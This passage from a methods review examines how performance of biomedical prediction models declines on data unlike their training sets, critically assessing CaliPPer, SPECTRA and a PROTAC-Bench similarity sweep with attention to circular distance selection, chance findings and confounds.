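Here d is the bin's average distance and p̄ is the model's average predicted probability of binding in that bin. The other letters are fitted constants, with b restricted so that the curve doesn't rise with distance. The term βp̄ shifts the whole curve up or down depending on how much binding the model predicts for a dataset. Adding it raised the correlation between predicted and actual AUROC from 0.56 to 0.75 in the separate T-cell tests.

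The full method first estimates performance by reweighting labelled examples to resemble the new data, as in the hospital section. It then fits a curve to the estimate's errors at each distance and uses the curve to correct the estimate. Reweighting alone assumes that the labelled data cover the new inputs and that the rules of binding stay the same, and new epitopes can violate both assumptions. In one comparison, the AUROC values predicted by reweighting alone spanned only 0.13, while the actual values spanned 0.37.

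The table compares the full method's predictions with actual performance. Each result combines five models with two or three performance measures.

| Test | Predictions | Correlation with actual values | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells, cross-validation | 75 | 0.998 | 0.008 |
| T cells, separate test sets | 90 | 0.956 | 0.036 |
| B cells, cross-validation | 75 | 0.964 | 0.017 |
| B cells, separate test sets | 30 | 0.407 | 0.070 |

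The correlations are inflated because AUROC, AP and F1 have different typical values. A method that predicted only the typical value of each metric would already have a high correlation.

A simple baseline for judging CaliPPer's errors is to guess a model's performance on one cross-validation fold from its average on the other four. Based on the published variation between folds, this guess would be off by about 0.018 for T cells and 0.013 for B cells, if F1 varies as much as the other measures. CaliPPer clearly improves on it for T cells but not for B cells.

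On the separate B-cell test sets, the actual AUROC values had a standard deviation of 0.09. Guessing their average every time would give an error of about 0.07, the same as CaliPPer's, although a tester wouldn't know that average in advance. On the separate T-cell test sets, the standard deviation was 0.20, so guessing the average would give an error of about 0.16, more than four times CaliPPer's. The T-cell results are therefore the best evidence that the method works.

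Predictions for single targets were less accurate. The average error was 0.088 over 35 epitopes for one T-cell model and 0.102 over 59 antigen variants for one B-cell model. Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to five published models, including one that predicts whether small molecules act as antibiotics. Adding distance to reweighting barely reduced the average error in AUROC, from 0.033 to 0.031, but reduced the error in AP more, from 0.105 to 0.087. The researchers warn that predictions become less reliable when the new data are farther away than any of the labelled data used to fit the curve.

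CaliPPer can also use distance to re-rank single candidates. It estimates how often positive and negative predictions are right at each distance, and adjusts each score accordingly. In one of the five studies, researchers tested 100 protein fragments from cancer patients for an immune response, and 15 produced one. The original model's top five candidates included none of those 15, while the top five after re-ranking included three. A random order would do at least that well about 2% of the time. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, especially since it is the most striking of the five results.

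### Choosing a distance because its curve declines

Zheng and colleagues require a distance to correlate negatively with performance across bins, and the relation must hold across test sets, data splits and models. Requiring a negative correlation makes sense if the distance is used to predict performance. But if a tester keeps only distances whose curves decline, the decline is no longer evidence that performance generally falls on unfamiliar data.

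Other distances gave much weaker correlations. A simple edit distance on the CDR3β chain had an average correlation with AP of 0.43 in absolute value, compared with 0.87 for the full method using the same type of edit distance. Zheng and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark of 50 T-cell models, which found a correlation below 0.1 between performance and average edit distance. A tester using either of these distances would have concluded that distance mattered much less, or not at all.

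Zheng and colleagues credit the chain weighting for the improvement from 0.43 to 0.87, but the simple distance also differs from theirs by averaging over all the training data instead of the nearest examples and by ignoring the epitope. Every test epitope in the cross-validation was new, so a distance based only on the receptor misses the most obvious source of unfamiliarity. Distance to the nearest training epitopes would be a better comparison and might do nearly as well as the full method.

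Trying many distances can also produce a convincing curve by chance. With eight bins and no real relation, about 2.5% of distances would have a correlation below −0.71, the level that counts as significant. A tester who tried 20 unrelated distances would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one below that level. Real candidates resemble one another, so the chance is lower in practice. Zheng and colleagues calculated the chain weights without looking at performance, so those weights aren't fitted to the curve. But they chose the type of similarity separately for T cells, B cells and each of the five published models.

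Held-out data can rule out a chance result if the tester fixes the distance before looking at the data. On the six separate T-cell test sets, two from outside databases, AP and AUROC again declined as distance increased. A relation found by chance would be very unlikely to recur so consistently.

This test is weaker because Zheng and colleagues kept only 9,562 of the 121,546 pairs in one of the outside databases. They left out pairs for pathogens unrelated to SARS because AUROC on them was only 0.50 to 0.54, too close to guessing to show a decline with distance. They place these pairs at the far end of the curve, where it has already flattened. Including them would have supported the curve if that is right, but would have counted against it if some were close to the training data.

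Held-out data can't show whether a distance measures unfamiliarity or some other kind of difficulty. For example, if long epitopes are hard to predict however many a model has seen, and the chosen distance grows with length, performance will fall with distance on every new test set. A tester could add some of the distant examples to the training data and see whether performance on similar examples improves. If it doesn't, those examples were hard for some other reason.

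In *Chemical space separation*, Reimer, Do and Green (2026) describe a similar circularity in drug research, where people often call a test set difficult because models do badly on it. By that definition, no model can generalize to difficult data, because the test set counts as easy once a model does well. They recommend measuring the similarity between training and test molecules without using any model's performance. They found that on three of eight datasets, two common methods of creating harder test sets produced test molecules at least as similar to the training molecules as a random split did.

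### SPECTRA: new splits at chosen levels of similarity

CaliPPer sorts examples from existing test sets. SPECTRA, the method in *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024), instead creates a series of training and test sets that are less and less similar to each other.

1. Define when two examples count as similar, such as when two protein sequences match at more than 30% of their aligned positions.
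2. Link every similar pair of examples.
3. Put the examples in random order. Keep the first and delete each example linked to it with a fixed probability, called the spectral parameter. Move to the next remaining example and repeat.
4. Divide the examples that remain into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
5. Train a new model on the training part and score it on the test part.
6. Repeat with spectral parameters from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, using three random splits at each.

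A spectral parameter of 0 gives an ordinary random split, while at 1 no test example is similar to any training example. The area under the curve of performance plotted against the spectral parameter summarizes how well a model does over the whole range.

Ektefaie and colleagues applied SPECTRA to 18 datasets and 19 models, and performance generally fell as the training and test data became less similar. In predicting from DNA whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin, logistic regression had an AUROC above 0.9 on random splits, but 0.5, no better than guessing, when training and test data shared no mutations. Three other models stayed above 0.7 without shared mutations. The area under logistic regression's curve of performance against the spectral parameter was still 0.86, so a model can have a high area and still do no better than guessing on unfamiliar data. The area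 also weights all values of the spectral parameter equally, even if the data the model will be used on are not spread evenly across them.

Performance can vary a lot between splits with the same spectral parameter. For a convolutional network on the rifampicin task, the standard deviation of AUROC among the least similar splits was 0.08 to 0.10. The network did worse when the resistance mutations in the test data covered a different stretch of the gene from those in the training data. This difference had a rank correlation of −0.51 with AUROC at a spectral parameter of 0.9. The definition of similarity didn't capture it because it counted only shared mutations. A larger model that reads longer stretches of the sequence wasn't affected.

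Pretraining data can matter too. Across only five tasks, the area under the curve for the protein model ESM2 had a rank correlation of 0.9 with the similarity between the task's data and ESM2's pretraining sequences. This suggests that distance from the labelled training set alone may overstate how unfamiliar an example is to a pretrained model.

SPECTRA trains a new model for each point on its curve, whereas every point on a degradation curve comes from the same fixed classifier. SPECTRA therefore evaluates a way of building models, and its results depend on how much training data is left at each step. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 molecules in 100 clusters of ten, and molecules are similar only to others in their cluster. A random split gives 800 molecules for training and 200 for testing. At a spectral parameter of 1, only one molecule per cluster remains, which leaves 80 for training and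 20 for testing. With a tenth of the training data, the model would probably do worse even on molecules similar to those it was trained on.

Reimer and colleagues ran SPECTRA on their eight small-molecule datasets and found that performance fell in all of them as similarity decreased. Scores also varied more at low similarity, which they attribute to the smaller datasets and the difficulty of the task. A tester could estimate the effect of dataset size by also training on random splits of the same reduced size. If performance falls equally on those splits, the cause is having less data rather than lower similarity. This comparison is imperfect because keeping one molecule per cluster also changes the mix, giving rare types of molecule more weight.

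### Similarity ceilings on PROTAC-Bench

PROTACs are drug molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein. Klamt, Nejdl and Tang assembled PROTAC-Bench, a set of 10,748 PROTAC measurements on 173 target proteins, in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026). In May 2026, they published a SPECTRA-style sweep that tested how well a random forest separated active molecules from inactive ones.

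Similarity here is the Tanimoto score, the number of structural features that two molecules share divided by the number found in either. Two molecules with 40 features each, 30 of them shared, have 50 distinct features between them, so their score is 30/50 = 0.6. Each ceiling in the table is the highest score that any test molecule was allowed to have with any training molecule.

| Similarity ceiling | Average AUROC | Fall from the row above | Standard deviation over five runs |
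|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.898 | – | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.887 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 0.80 | 0.826 | 0.061 | 0.004 |
| 0.70 | 0.768 | 0.058 | 0.016 |
| 0.60 | 0.744 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| 0.50 | 0.652 | 0.092 | 0.039 |

AUROC fell by 0.246 over the range, far more than the variation between runs. The area under the plot of AUROC across this range, divided by the range's width, is 0.790. This value can't be compared directly with areas from SPECTRA studies that cover the whole range from 0 to 1, because this sweep leaves out the least similar molecules.

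Klamt and colleagues couldn't extend the sweep below 0.50 because almost no test molecules were that dissimilar from the training molecules. Each fold usually had between zero and four test molecules whose similarity to the closest training molecule was below 0.4, and these were often all active or all inactive, which leaves AUROC undefined. The results are least certain just above this gap, where the standard deviation is almost 40 times as large as at the top of the table. Testing less similar molecules would require holding out whole targets or chemical families instead of starting from random splits.

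Klamt and colleagues trained new forests for the sweep, so differences in training data may again have affected the results. If they enforced the ceiling by removing training molecules, the forests at low ceilings had less training data. Their account of the sparse end suggests that they removed test molecules instead. In that case, the amount of training data stayed about the same, but the test sets are nested, because every molecule below 0.50 is also below 0.60. As with the loan data, nesting makes the decline look more gradual than it would in separate bins.

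They also tested the forest on targets absent from training, where AUROC averaged 0.668. This is higher than the last point on the sweep, 0.652, although they describe it as lower than every point. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the result for new targets averages a separate AUROC for each target, while the sweep appears to rank molecules for all targets together. When molecules are ranked together, a model can raise its AUROC by giving higher scores to molecules for targets that have more active ones. On random splits, ranking them together raises AUROC from 0.755 to 0.902.

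Differences between laboratories may explain part of the decline with similarity. When two laboratories measured the same molecule, the concentrations they reported for its effect typically differed by a factor of 3.7. A test molecule with a close match in the training data may often come from the same publication, and so the same laboratory, as that match, while a less similar one probably comes from elsewhere. On 36 targets with data from several publications, AUROC was 0.802 on random splits and 0.678 when the forest had to predict the results of a publication left out of training. Klamt and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in measurement. But leaving out a publication also removes many of the molecules most similar to the test molecules from the training data, so some of the gap could come from unfamiliar chemistry.
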